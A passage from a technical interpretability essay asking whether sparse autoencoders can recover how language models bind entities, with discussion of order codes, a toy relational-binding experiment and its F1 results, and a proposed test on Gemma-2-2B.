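Order codes could still be ordinary latents. Suppose a model marks 30% of tokens with one of 20 order codes, each with its own direction and all equally common. Each code would then be active on 1.5% of tokens, far below the 10% threshold for dense latents. In real text, low positions would be more common than high ones, so a latent for "first" might be dense and one for "ninth" very rare. A latent for "second entity in a list" would also have a fixed meaning, even though the second entity differs between texts, just as a latent for "word after a comma" would have a fixed meaning even though the words differ.

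The codes fill only a few dimensions, but they could still be dense, because a three-dimensional subspace can be in use on every token. The dense subspace in Gemma-2-2B, for example, is small and frequently used. Low dimension makes a code easy to find with methods such as Lee and colleagues' contrast of matching and non-matching pairs, but it doesn't ensure that an SAE would divide the code into sparse latents.

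Lexical retrieval gives the clearest case for sparsity. If the vector at "Thailand" carries a copy of "Bob", a dictionary needs a second "Bob" latent that means "Bob is the person in this clause". A thousand names need a thousand such latents, each rarely active and with one meaning. The lexical part of the binding would then be sparse except for the retrieval operation, which still matches two tokens.

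Binding by multiplication can also keep vectors sparse. *Variable Binding for Sparse Distributed Representations* (2020) compares ways of binding vectors that are mostly zero. The best one divides each vector into blocks with a single active entry per block, and binds two vectors by adding the positions of their active entries, wrapping round at the end of the block. With blocks of ten, an entry at position 3 bound to one at position 9 gives position 2. The result has as many active entries as each input, and subtracting one input's positions recovers the other's. All vectors must have this block structure, and there is no sign that language models use such a code.

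The matches may also be sparse. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) breaks a head's attention scores into terms from its weight matrices. In a toy model, a few terms made up the score only when the two tokens contained a pair of features that the head matches. In Pythia, the scores of heads that help complete a sentence about two people with the right name generally became concentrated in fewer terms as training went on. If binding heads behave the same way, a short list of feature pairs would explain most of their attention.

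### Tests on binding tasks

The closest thing to a direct test is *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, which trained a toy two-layer attention-only transformer on lists of facts and then checked whether SAEs recover the code the model uses to bind them. *Investigating Relational Composition*, a project write-up with matching figures, gives the details.

Each prompt contains five to eight facts, each made of an entity, a relation and a second entity. The prompt then ends with a relation and an entity, and the model has to supply the missing second entity, which it did without error. At the comma after each fact, one head in the first layer writes an address made from the entity and the relation, and another writes the answer. In the second layer, each head at the question mark finds the comma with the matching address. In the test prompts, the right comma always had the highest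 score.

For each of the 1,000 combinations of entity and relation, the researchers averaged the address vectors and compared the average with a sum:

address ≈ μ + u_entity + v_relation

Here μ is a vector that all the addresses share. The sum accounted for 99.8% of the variation between the combinations. To check that the model uses the address, the researchers copied the right address to a wrong comma, which left the model undecided between the two answers. When they also corrupted the original address, the model strongly favored the wrong answer.

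They then trained SAEs with 1,024 latents, about eight active at a time, on the output of the address head and on the residual stream after the first layer. For every entity, relation, answer and full address, they found the latent that best identified it and computed its F1 score. The score is 1 if the latent is active exactly when it should be, and falls with false alarms and misses.

| Where the SAE was trained | What the latent should identify | Average best F1 | Linear probe accuracy |
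|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the address head | Entity | 0.585 | 100% |
| Output of the address head | Relation | 0.778 | 100% |
| Residual stream | Answer | 0.958 | 100% |
| Residual stream | Full address (entity and relation) | 0.195 | 100% |

The SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, and the model kept its full accuracy when it ran on the reconstructions, so the latents contained the binding information. That information was spread over several latents, whereas the answers had nearly one clean latent each.

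If the address is a sum, a score of 0.195 for full addresses is about what a good dictionary would get. The ideal dictionary would have latents for entities and for relations and none for full addresses. Suppose the 1,000 combinations come from 100 entities and 10 relations. A perfect latent for an entity would be active for all ten of its relations, so as a detector of one full address it would have perfect recall but only 10% precision, for an F1 of about 0.18. The scores for entities and relations are the disappointing ones, because 110 latents would have been enough and the SAE had 1,024. The SAE was allowed eight active latents where two would do, so training may have put little pressure on it to separate the parts cleanly.

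The write-up describes the result as a small example of the dark-matter concern rather than a full case. That seems fair because the model is tiny and its addresses are the words themselves, which makes them closer to lexical retrieval than to an order code.

A failure like this also doesn't show that the underlying structure is dense. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) examines SAEs on data whose true dictionary is known, and finds that they fail mostly because they learn the wrong directions. Replacing the encoder with a slower, more careful search for the active latents hardly helped when the dictionary stayed the same. Another method of learning the dictionary also failed when there were 5,000 latents to find. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that a failed search for a feature may be due to the choice of activations, the constraints on the dictionary,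 the training data or the encoder.

There seems to be no published test of binding IDs in a pretrained language model against a dictionary. One could use the SAEs that already exist for Gemma-2-2B, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues have mapped the model's retrieval mechanisms:

1. Replace the activations at the entities and attributes of a list with their SAE reconstructions, and ask about each group. If accuracy falls to chance while the model still names things from the list, the SAE has kept the words and lost the binding.
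2. If accuracy holds, project the difference vectors between order codes onto the latents, and see how many latents it takes to swap two groups.
3. Measure how often those latents are active in ordinary text, and read the passages where they are.

If two or three rarely active latents swapped the groups and responded to second items in all kinds of text, that would settle the questions about frequency, number of directions and fixed meaning in favour of sparsity. If hundreds of latents each contributed a little, that would suggest that the dictionary breaks the code into pieces. In either case, explaining how the model finds the match would still require the table of feature pairs.
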